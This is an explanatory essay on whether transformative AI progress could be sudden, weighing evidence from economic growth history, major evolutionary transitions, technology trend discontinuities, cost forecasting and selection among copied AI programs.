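Farming spread slowly. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) very roughly dates its earliest beginnings to perhaps 20,000 years ago and its arrival in Britain to about 6,500 years ago. People in several parts of the world took it up independently, so the economy did not change at a single time or place.

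No one alive at the time could have noticed the change in growth. At Hanson's farming rate, a village of 1,000 people gains about 23 in 30 years, fewer than it might lose in one bad winter. Farming didn't make people visibly better off either. DeLong says the first farmers became shorter, sicker and more unequal. They could see fields where their grandparents had hunted, but they had no reason to think the human population was now growing hundreds of times faster.

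The Industrial Revolution was quicker and more local. Garfinkel notes that Britain and its close neighbours produced most of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times Britain's population, made little technical progress. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions doesn't resolve this, because Britain and China are in the same region. Christiano was willing to treat Britain's lead as noise. He thought China might have industrialised within a few more centuries, which is a short delay on the scale of these models. He may be right, but a theory that allows for errors of 500 years is hard to refute using European history since 1500.

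British growth rose gradually. In the 1980s and 1990s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the estimates of growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. In later work with Terence Mills, Crafts estimated that British output grew about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century, with a rate nearer 1% at the start of that second period.

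These figures don't fit neatly into Hanson's modes. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years, nearly eight times as fast as in his farming mode. Britain grew at this rate long before it had steam engines, though some of that growth was recovery from the Black Death. At 2%, output doubles every 35 years, much slower than the 6.3 years of his industrial mode. If a new mode had started in Britain and spread outwards, Britain should have reached the new rate first, but its growth never came close to that rate.

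Garfinkel found that prominent historians still mostly favour a "phase transition", a fundamental change in which some barrier fell or a new feedback began. In Robert Allen's version, trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal. This eventually made growth depend on steady innovation. Such a change could take generations to appear in output figures, so gradual growth doesn't rule it out.

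People at the time were slow to see that growth had changed. DeLong (2000) dates the idea of progress to the eighteenth century but visible progress only to the nineteenth. In 1798, Malthus argued that population would keep pressing against the food supply, shortly before this stopped being true in Britain. His view was reasonable because earlier booms had faded, including one in Song dynasty China, where population may have doubled between 1000 and 1200 and where, by one estimate, iron production around the year 1000 matched Europe's in 1700. Nobody in 1750 could have told from growth figures that Britain's boom would last.

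### Was there a take-off at all?

In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2016), Ron Nielsen concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of economic growth. He plotted 1 divided by output, as Yakovenko later did with population. The plot for the world stayed close to a straight line from the year 1000 to 1955, which indicates hyperbolic growth, then left that line 17 years before output would have reached infinity. The plot for Western Europe followed a straight line from 1500 to 1900. Nielsen found no bend in either plot around the Industrial Revolution. He was arguing against the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which describes a sudden escape from stagnation.

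The Industrial Revolution also looks unremarkable in a plot of doubling time against the size of the world economy, where it falls almost exactly on the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020). AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and has no settled view on the question.

Nielsen's graph is badly suited to finding a take-off, because dividing 1 by output squeezes the recent data together. On his fitted line for the world, a 20% error in 1900 looks about a thirteenth as big as the same error in the year 1000. His data also contain only two points before 1500, for the years 1 and 1000, and the one for the year 1 lies 77% away from the curve. The line's early stretch therefore depends on a single 500-year interval. Yakovenko, using a population record that went back much further, found a clear bend around 1693. Even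 Nielsen's own method shows a break in Africa, where growth switched around 1820 to a path more than four times as steep.

A more basic problem is that Galor's theory is about income per person, while Nielsen tested total output. Output grew almost entirely through population growth before industrialization, and increasingly through higher output per person afterwards. Total output could have risen smoothly throughout, even though the main reason for its growth changed.

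### What better data could settle

In every series, growth has been much faster since 1800 than before, which rules out a single exponential for all of history. It remains unclear whether growth was already speeding up between the rise of farming and the rise of industry. The answer depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1, and Christiano reckoned that a 50% error in that estimate would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration. Fitting more curves to the existing estimates won't reduce this uncertainty, but better archaeology might help narrow it down.

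Growth may not even be exponential within a mode. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages across countries and periods. If they are right, productivity growth slows in percentage terms unless something new comes along, and a "mode" is closer to a burst that gradually fades.

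The recent past distinguishes the two views better. If growth were hyperbolic, it should have kept accelerating after 1960, and it didn't. A series of growth modes allows for long stretches of steady growth, so the past sixty years are stronger evidence against the hyperbolic view, although Hanson's particular numbers were also too high.

This doesn't make an explosion much less likely, as Cold Takes and Roodman both point out. If growth has jumped twice, it could jump again, and on Hanson's figures it would then reach physical limits within decades. The warning sign of a hyperbola would be a rising growth rate across the whole economy, whereas a new mode would begin in a small sector growing far faster than everything around it. Such sectors are common, and Hanson observed that nearly all slow down once the size of the rest of the economy starts to limit them.

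## Were the great transitions in life and human evolution sudden?

Hanson listed the growth of animal brains before his economic modes, and other writers look for a pattern going back to the first cells. If complex cells, animals and people each appeared abruptly, there would be plenty of precedent for machine intelligence doing the same. But biologists may call a change sudden even if it took twenty million years, so how long each transition took matters as much as the pattern.

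### What changes in a major transition

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced life's growing complexity to a few events. In most of them, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole that reproduced as a unit. These events also brought new ways of storing or passing on information. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry revised the list to seven.

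| Transition | What joined together | New way of storing or passing on information |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Self-copying molecules | Genes enclosed in a cell |
| Genetic code | Networks of cooperating molecules | A code that translates genes into proteins |
| Eukaryotic cells | Different kinds of simple cell | Several genomes working together in one cell |
| Plastids (the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight) | A eukaryotic cell and a cell that lived on sunlight | Another genome in the same cell |
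| Multicellular bodies | Single cells | Chemical settings that tell each cell which genes to use |
| Colonies such as those of ants | Individual animals | Signals and social learning |
| Human societies | People, including non-relatives | Language with complex syntax |

Biologists disagree about whether the emergence of human societies was a major evolutionary transition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count a change as a major transition only if the group's members can no longer reproduce outside it and have almost no conflicts of interest within it, and human societies meet neither condition.

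Eukaryotic cells, which make up every animal, plant and fungus, arose from a merger between two simple cells, an archaeon and a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which release energy from food. No living species preserves the steps in between, so *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates them using 135 families of genes that duplicated along the way. Copies of a gene accumulate differences over time, which serve as a rough clock. The archaeon's line split from its closest known relatives between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago. By the time the bacterium entered the host, around 2.2 billion years ago, the host already had an internal skeleton, a system of membranes and a nucleus. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived roughly half a billion years later.

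The whole process took about 1.1 billion years on these dates, but it may have been shorter. The starting date will move later if a closer relative of the host is discovered. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, also objects that the bacterium's arrival would have exposed the host's genes to damaging oxygen compounds. The genes would then have mutated faster, so the clock would overestimate how much time had passed. This objection is weaker for the bacterium's side of the family tree, which still spans about 600 million years, because the bacterium was already adapted to oxygen.

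Multicellular life has evolved at least 45 times. In *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* (2024), Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues dated the steps toward it in volvocine algae, a freshwater group that ranges from single swimming cells to *Volvox*, a ball of hundreds or thousands of cells. The line that led to *Volvox* split from its single-celled relatives about 274 million years ago. Within 27 million years it had evolved small colonies whose cells stayed connected and swam together. Specialised reproductive cells didn't appear until about 129 million years ago, and the unequal cell divisions that produce them in one well-studied species came about 30 million years later. These dates are molecular clock estimates, because the algae left no reliable fossils, and one of the four clock methods gave dates about 130 million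 years more recent.

The first step toward multicellular life can be much faster than the later ones. In the laboratory, single-celled yeast has evolved into clusters in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. A single mutation stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that making the clusters 20,000 times larger took another 400 to 600 rounds of growth and selection, because the yeast had to evolve longer cells, stronger bonds and tangled branches to hold the larger clusters together.

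### Selection carried on

Chromosomes are an example of selection continuing while the unit it acted on changed. Early genes probably copied themselves separately inside primitive cells. Linking them into a chromosome made them slower to copy, so competition among genes within a cell favoured the unlinked ones. But a cell with linked genes was less likely to lose an essential gene when it divided. In Szathmáry's models, this advantage, together with less competition inside the cell, was large enough for chromosomes to spread.

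Each new yeast cluster descends from a single cell, so its cells are almost identical genetically, and selection acts mostly on differences between clusters rather than within them. West and colleagues found the same condition in nature, where permanent multicellular bodies evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing. Slime moulds have never become permanently multicellular. Their cells gather from different places, and some cheat by benefiting from the group without doing their share of the work.

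The great transitions are good evidence for the continuity model's claim about process, because variation, inheritance and competition produced the new units and then continued among them. But they also suggest that a continuous process can be hard to predict. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that ordinary pressures, such as selection for efficiency, can radically change what can evolve next. Someone who understood natural selection perfectly but had seen only single cells would have had little chance of predicting an elephant. Some biologists now ask whether humans and AI could undergo a transition of their own.

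### How long is "sudden"?

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium. They argued that most fossil species change very little for long periods, and that most change in body form happens quickly, when a new species branches off. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* notes that "quickly" here can mean a few hundred thousand years. If a species lasts five million years and takes 100,000 years to form, its formation occupies only 2% of its history. That can look instantaneous in the fossil record, even though it spans 100,000 generations for an animal that breeds once a year.

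The pattern is common but not universal. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that fossil studies have found slow change, stasis, sudden change and switches between them, and that steady change in one direction is the rarest. Some apparent jumps result from gaps in the rock record. If a trait drifts gradually while no sediment builds up, the fossils above and below the gap will look abruptly different. Such gaps can't explain the long periods of stasis, though, because a trait that isn't changing will look the same on both sides.

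Punctuated change doesn't require a special kind of evolution either. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, analysed a simple model of a large population with rare mutations. The population hardly changed most of the time, then changed rapidly when a useful mutation spread. An old process produced an abrupt curve, as in Hanson's forecast.

The Cambrian explosion is a much larger event. Most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record within 20 to 25 million years, starting about 540 million years ago. Twenty-five million years would last nine minutes if life's roughly four-billion-year history were compressed into a day, but it is also about 80 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

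Fossils make the Cambrian explosion look more abrupt than it was. Genetic clocks generally put the origin of animals earlier, and the hard skeletons that evolved around this time made animals much more likely to leave fossils. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* considers the idea of a sudden burst of genetic innovation misleading. But better preservation probably doesn't explain all of the apparent abruptness. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* finds that animals evolved unusually fast from well before the Cambrian until its earliest part.

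The Cambrian explosion happened in two phases. Zhuravlev and Wood (2018), in *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, studied 430 fossil species from Siberia. Early relatives of molluscs and similar animals appeared about 542 million years ago and diversified first. Members of the modern groups appeared about five million years later but did not diversify much until about 522 million years ago. An extinction about 513 million years ago devastated the early relatives, but the modern groups lost few species.

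### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a general reason why long quiet periods might end in explosive growth. New things arise by combining existing ones, as in Arthur and Polak's circuits, so at any time only some things are one step away from existing. Kauffman calls these the "adjacent possible". Each new thing makes further combinations possible.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied a simple formula for this process:

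Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

Here Mₜ is the number of things that exist at step t, and μ is the fraction that disappears at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from Mₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that succeed. The sum runs from i = 2 to i = Mₜ.

If nothing disappears and every combination works, two things can be combined in one way, which makes three things in total. Those three form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven things have 120 combinations, which brings it to 127, and the next step gives about 10³⁸. The formula counts some combinations more than once, but without the repeats the sequence still runs 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷.

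If only 1% of combinations succeed, growth is much slower at first. It takes about 52 steps to go from two things to three, another 16 to reach four, and six or seven more to reach five. By step 85 the total has passed ten billion. The rule was the same throughout, even though almost nothing happened in the first 50 steps.

Cortês and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which most new things are modifications of a single old one. Their example is dogs, which evolve by mutating and breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genomes with those of unrelated species such as coffee. In this version, the number of things grows by a steady 1% per step for about 200 steps, then explodes with essentially no warning. If this kind of mechanism is at work, a long exponential trend is weak evidence against a coming explosion.

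The equation leaves out the work of finding and testing combinations. A society with 127 tools can't try 10³⁸ combinations of them. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit based on the number of inventors but leave this for later work. In Kremer's theory, by contrast, the number of people is the main limit on growth.

As in Roodman's growth model, the total becomes infinite only if the steps are infinitely short. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, argue that real systems consist of separate events, so the date of the infinity is little help in predicting when growth will slow down. Step length would also matter for self-improving machines.

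They also found that combination doesn't always lead to an explosion. The US patent office assigns codes to the technologies that patents combine. The number of codes grew roughly linearly for most of the record, while the number of patents grew exponentially, with no singularity. How fast combinations multiply depends partly on how fast new components appear.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

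The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil proposed the "law of accelerating returns" in 1999. He argued that evolution, in both life and technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so change keeps speeding up. When one technology nears its limits, another replaces it. In his simple model, better computers help people gain knowledge faster, and more knowledge leads to better computers, so computing power grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Computing power never becomes infinite in either case, so the singularity that Kurzweil expects around 2045 is the point when change becomes too fast and profound for people to follow.

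In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil supported his law of accelerating returns with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink roughly in proportion to the time left before the present. This pattern is hyperbolic and doesn't match Kurzweil's own model.

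The usual objection is that people remember recent events in more detail. If somebody picks events from 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on, each gap is 90% of the older event's age, and the chart shows a perfect straight line regardless of what happened. A scholar in 1500 who chose milestones this way would have concluded that history was accelerating towards 1500.

A list of 27 milestones that Bellina and colleagues take from Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis shows how a gradual transition can look sudden. It combines complex cells, sex, photosynthesis, atmospheric oxygen and plate tectonics into a single milestone two billion years ago, although complex cells alone may have taken a billion years to evolve. Seven of the 27 milestones fall within the past 2,500 years, including separate entries for democracy and the Renaissance.

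Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found a similar trend. This makes it unlikely that he chose the milestones to fit his theory, but the lists all come from people who lived at about the same time and share the same view of the past. Modis, who had collected many of the lists, later argued that a singularity can't happen because growth eventually levels off.

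The early gaps may also have had causes unrelated to those of the later gaps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that complex cells and animals could evolve only once the Earth's environment became suitable for them. If so, the early gaps could be long because the environment changed slowly, rather than because evolution was slow to produce new forms of life.

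Technology changes faster today than living things did two billion years ago, but the milestones don't provide a reliable date for a singularity. Bellina and colleagues' smooth model put it at 2058, give or take 18 years, for the list of 27, and at 2016 for a different list. Earlier fits to the two lists had given 2029 and 2027. Bellina and colleagues also count the ages on the list back from 2020, which places the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, about 20 years too late. Counting from 2000 fits those events better and would move the 2058 date to 2038.

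They also used a step-by-step version to forecast new milestones in 2045 and 2065, and concluded that history could pass the supposed singularity without a break. But in their calculation each gap is about a third shorter than the one before. If that pattern continues, the gaps add up to a limited span of time, and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2103. Treating milestones as separate events prevents an infinity only if the gaps between them can't shrink below some minimum length.

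### From ape to human

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human evolution is a precedent for a sudden jump in intelligence. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same structure, and the two lineages split only several million years ago. Yet humans have visited the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as twigs to fish for termites. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI might cross a similar threshold.

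Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for their skill with technology. Some fairly simple changes could therefore have greatly improved their ability to invent things, but selection didn't particularly favor those changes. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look for improvements that make their systems more useful. If a simple change would help a great deal, somebody should find an early, weaker version of it first.

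This reply is strong, but it depends on how well developers can measure what they want. Companies train AI systems on tasks with clear scores, and an ability that those tasks don't measure could improve without anyone aiming for it.

Researchers who study cultural evolution question how much of the difference comes from individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because they learn from one another and build on what earlier generations discovered. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. Henrich also points to Tasmania, where people seem to have lost bone tools and other technologies during their long isolation.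 He attributes the loss to their having too few people to learn from, though some archaeologists dispute this.

Accumulated learning still requires some version of Yudkowsky's threshold. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to speak or do algebra, so something in the brain had to change before culture could accumulate. But the important threshold may have been the point at which people learned from others faster than knowledge was lost, and a small improvement in learning could have been enough to cross it.

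The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI can't repeat this jump in the same way. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and culture removed that limit for humans. AI systems already learn from a vast store of human writing. They might still gain from a further step, because developers can copy everything a trained model has learned, while each human child has to start again.

The human transition was also slow by human standards. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with brains close to today's size, but farming began only about 11,000 years ago, after 96% of our species' history had passed. On Hanson's figures, the human economy would have doubled only about once before then.

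## How often do individual technologies jump ahead of their trend?

Individual technologies provide many more cases to study than the few great transitions in evolution and prehistory, most of which have uncertain dates, and their progress is often recorded every year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, looked for technologies that had jumped far ahead of their past trends, to learn how surprising such a jump would be in AI. It found ten events that clearly put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its past trend. Studies of costs, by contrast, mostly find progress steady enough to forecast.

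### Converting a jump into years

The AI Impacts team measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the old trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. A researcher then called the jump "robust" if they judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend.

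The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were "large" (at least 100 years), and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several records.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
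| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
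| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The last case is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when it reached 35 K. A year later, a new ceramic raised it to 93 K. At the old rate, that 58 K rise would have taken 141 years.

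The record at ordinary pressure had passed 130 K by 1993. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that this record stood for more than 30 years before researchers raised it to about 150 K. Since 1993, it has risen by an average of roughly half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before the jump.

### The bomb and the antibiotic

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table. Over more than a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to a little under twice. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times TNT. The bomb added more than eleven doublings, compared with just under two over the whole earlier period.

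But nuclear weapons brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost $16,800 (in 2014 dollars) per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's costs included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, though the comparison is rough because that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. However, power per weight also mattered a great deal in 1945, when it allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

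Penicillin is famous, but it caused no jump in the syphilis records that AI Impacts checked. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use, and neither deaths nor cases moved ten years ahead of trend. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug it replaced, but it was far less unpleasant to take, which probably meant more patients got treated. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of trend stands out.

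### What the jumps had in common

Some jumps required no sudden progress in the underlying technology. Planes had been gaining speed for years, and more quickly than ships, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. With enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners. The plane that made the first nonstop crossing was about four times as fast as a liner. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was also certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the trend in rockets could have predicted this.

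Other jumps happened because someone had unusual priorities. The German army gave up accuracy and payload for range in the Paris Gun because it wanted to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought that was a good idea. The ship lost money, and about 40 years passed before anyone built a heavier one.

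Whether the *Great Eastern* was a large jump depends on which curve is used as the trend. The size of Royal Navy warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that hyperbola, compared with about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend.

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Fifteen trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace tentatively concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely. But fast progress can also stop. The pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

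These frequencies come from a deliberate search for jumps, so they don't describe technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, and chose among them without a formal procedure. It left around 50 suggestions unexamined or unfinished. The measures also overlap, and four of the ten events come from three versions of transatlantic speed. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound, though it may have missed some jumps in trends it followed for only a short time.

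### How predictable are costs?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, chose their cases by a different rule. They took every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production, which gave them 62, from transistors to beer. They then pretended to be at some past date, fitted six formulas to the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Two of the formulas matter most here:

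Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units produced, and B, m and w are constants fitted to the data. Under Moore's law, which generalises the trend in computer chips, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's law, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg. Solar panel production, for example, was doubling about every three years, so a 10% fall in cost each year amounted to a 27% fall per doubling. If production suddenly surged, Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same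 rate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly forecasts go wrong. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a fixed trend μ plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year starts from the previous year's actual cost, so shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past changes, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about three times that of a five-year forecast.

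Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew about as the model predicted, once it allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. Long-range forecasts slightly overestimated progress. Some trends broke, but too rarely and too mildly to make forecasting useless.

The forecasts still had wide margins of error. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, the range was 0.4 to 11 cents. Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, which implies about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the actual figure as about $0.26, in slightly different dollars.

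Cost records would miss most of the jumps that AI Impacts found, because each record covers a single technology and starts only once that technology exists. The first plane across the Atlantic shows up as a jump in a record of crossing speeds, which also includes ships, but not in a record of aircraft costs, which has no ships to compare it with. Technologies can therefore improve steadily once they exist, even if replacing one with another causes a jump.

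Progress within a technology can also be uneven on a finer scale. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as memory speed, through 1.74 million product records. It counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. About 78% of these advances lasted a single year, and the first year supplied 79% of the improvement over three years. The second figure is high partly because every three-year window begins, by definition, with a large gain. The 26% threshold is also low by AI Impacts' standards, since a component that doubles in performance every two years improves by 41% a year without leaving its trend.

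### Exponentials made of S-curves

No technology can improve exponentially forever. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) uses the logistic equation to describe an S-shaped curve, which starts near zero, rises faster and faster up to a turning point, and then slows as it nears a ceiling:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is performance, y′ is the speed at which it improves, L is its ceiling and k is the early growth rate. Far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of k. The ceiling is hard to predict from early data because a technology at 5% of its ceiling grows only 5% more slowly than a pure exponential, and ordinary noise can hide the difference.

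A series of S-curves can nevertheless add up to a long exponential. Suppose a new technology reaches half its ceiling every ten years, each ceiling is ten times as high as the last, and each technology grows by 65% a year at first. Each curve is then followed ten years later by one of the same shape but ten times as large, so the total grows exactly tenfold each decade, or 26% a year. Within each decade, the total stays within about 10% of a smooth exponential, even though every technology eventually levels off.

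This works only if the technologies have the right ceilings and arrive at the right times. If each technology adds no more than the last one did, the total grows linearly. If each wait and each curve is 10% shorter than the one before, the waits add up to 100 years, and the total becomes infinite by then. If the next technology doesn't arrive, progress stops, as it did for superconductors after 1993. The S-curves don't explain why successors should arrive on schedule, and some don't. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time for the number of components on a chip lengthened from one year to two. But Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

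A smooth trend can also end because of something outside the technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen. They expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both kinds of cost have been falling by 12% a year, which would bring it to about $8 by 2050 if that continued. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. With that slowdown, the cost of solar power predicted by Wright's law for 2050 is $12 to $15.

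### What a narrow jump says about a general technology

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump was real, but only for short messages. Similar doubts apply when one narrow record is used to draw conclusions about a technology as general as AI.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a reason to expect smoother progress in a broad technology. Progress depends on many subproblems, and a breakthrough on one has a limited effect on the whole. If a system needs solutions to all of them, the unsolved ones remain bottlenecks, much as installation limits the gains from cheaper turbines. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out.

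The base rates still help in judging how surprising a jump is. In the AI Impacts sample, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. If 100 unrelated measures each had that chance, at least one would jump in most decades, so a jump somewhere among them would be unsurprising, unlike a jump in one measure chosen beforehand. Although rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, which is too much to dismiss.

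These rates are hard to apply to a fast-moving field because they measure jumps in years of progress at the earlier pace. Before nuclear weapons, explosives improved by about 12% per century. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became about 39% cheaper every year, so even a ten-year jump would have required the price to fall 150-fold at once. A field like that could change dramatically without a large jump by AI Impacts' definition.

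The DeepMind researchers also acknowledge that a large enough paradigm shift could create new subproblems and a different rate of progress, in which case the old base rate might not apply. Nuclear weapons were such a shift in explosives. A few years before the first ones were built, most physicists didn't think they were possible, and nothing in the record of chemical explosives suggested them.

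## Does selection carry on in a new substrate?

A long trend can break when one technology replaces another, as the trend in explosives did in 1945. The continuity model is compatible with such breaks if variation and selection continue in the new technology, even if that technology is software that writes other software. Whether they continue depends on what selection requires.

### Three conditions and no material

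In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. If all three hold, the variants that reproduce most become more common. The conditions don't require genes, cells or carbon, and Darwin applied selection to human languages in 1871. Philosophers call such a process substrate-neutral because it doesn't depend on the particular material, or substrate, in which it runs.

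Suppose many computers run copies of an AI program, and a new variant makes up 1% of the copies. The number of copies grows by 12% a month for the variant and by 10% for the rest. The ratio of new copies to old starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.018, each month. The variant makes up half of all copies when the ratio reaches 1:

months = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255

That is 21 years. Under the same law, the time is shorter if the variant grows faster or the copying cycle speeds up. If the variant grew by 50% a month instead, it would need only about 15 months. With growth of 12% and 10% a day rather than a month, it would reach half in 255 days.

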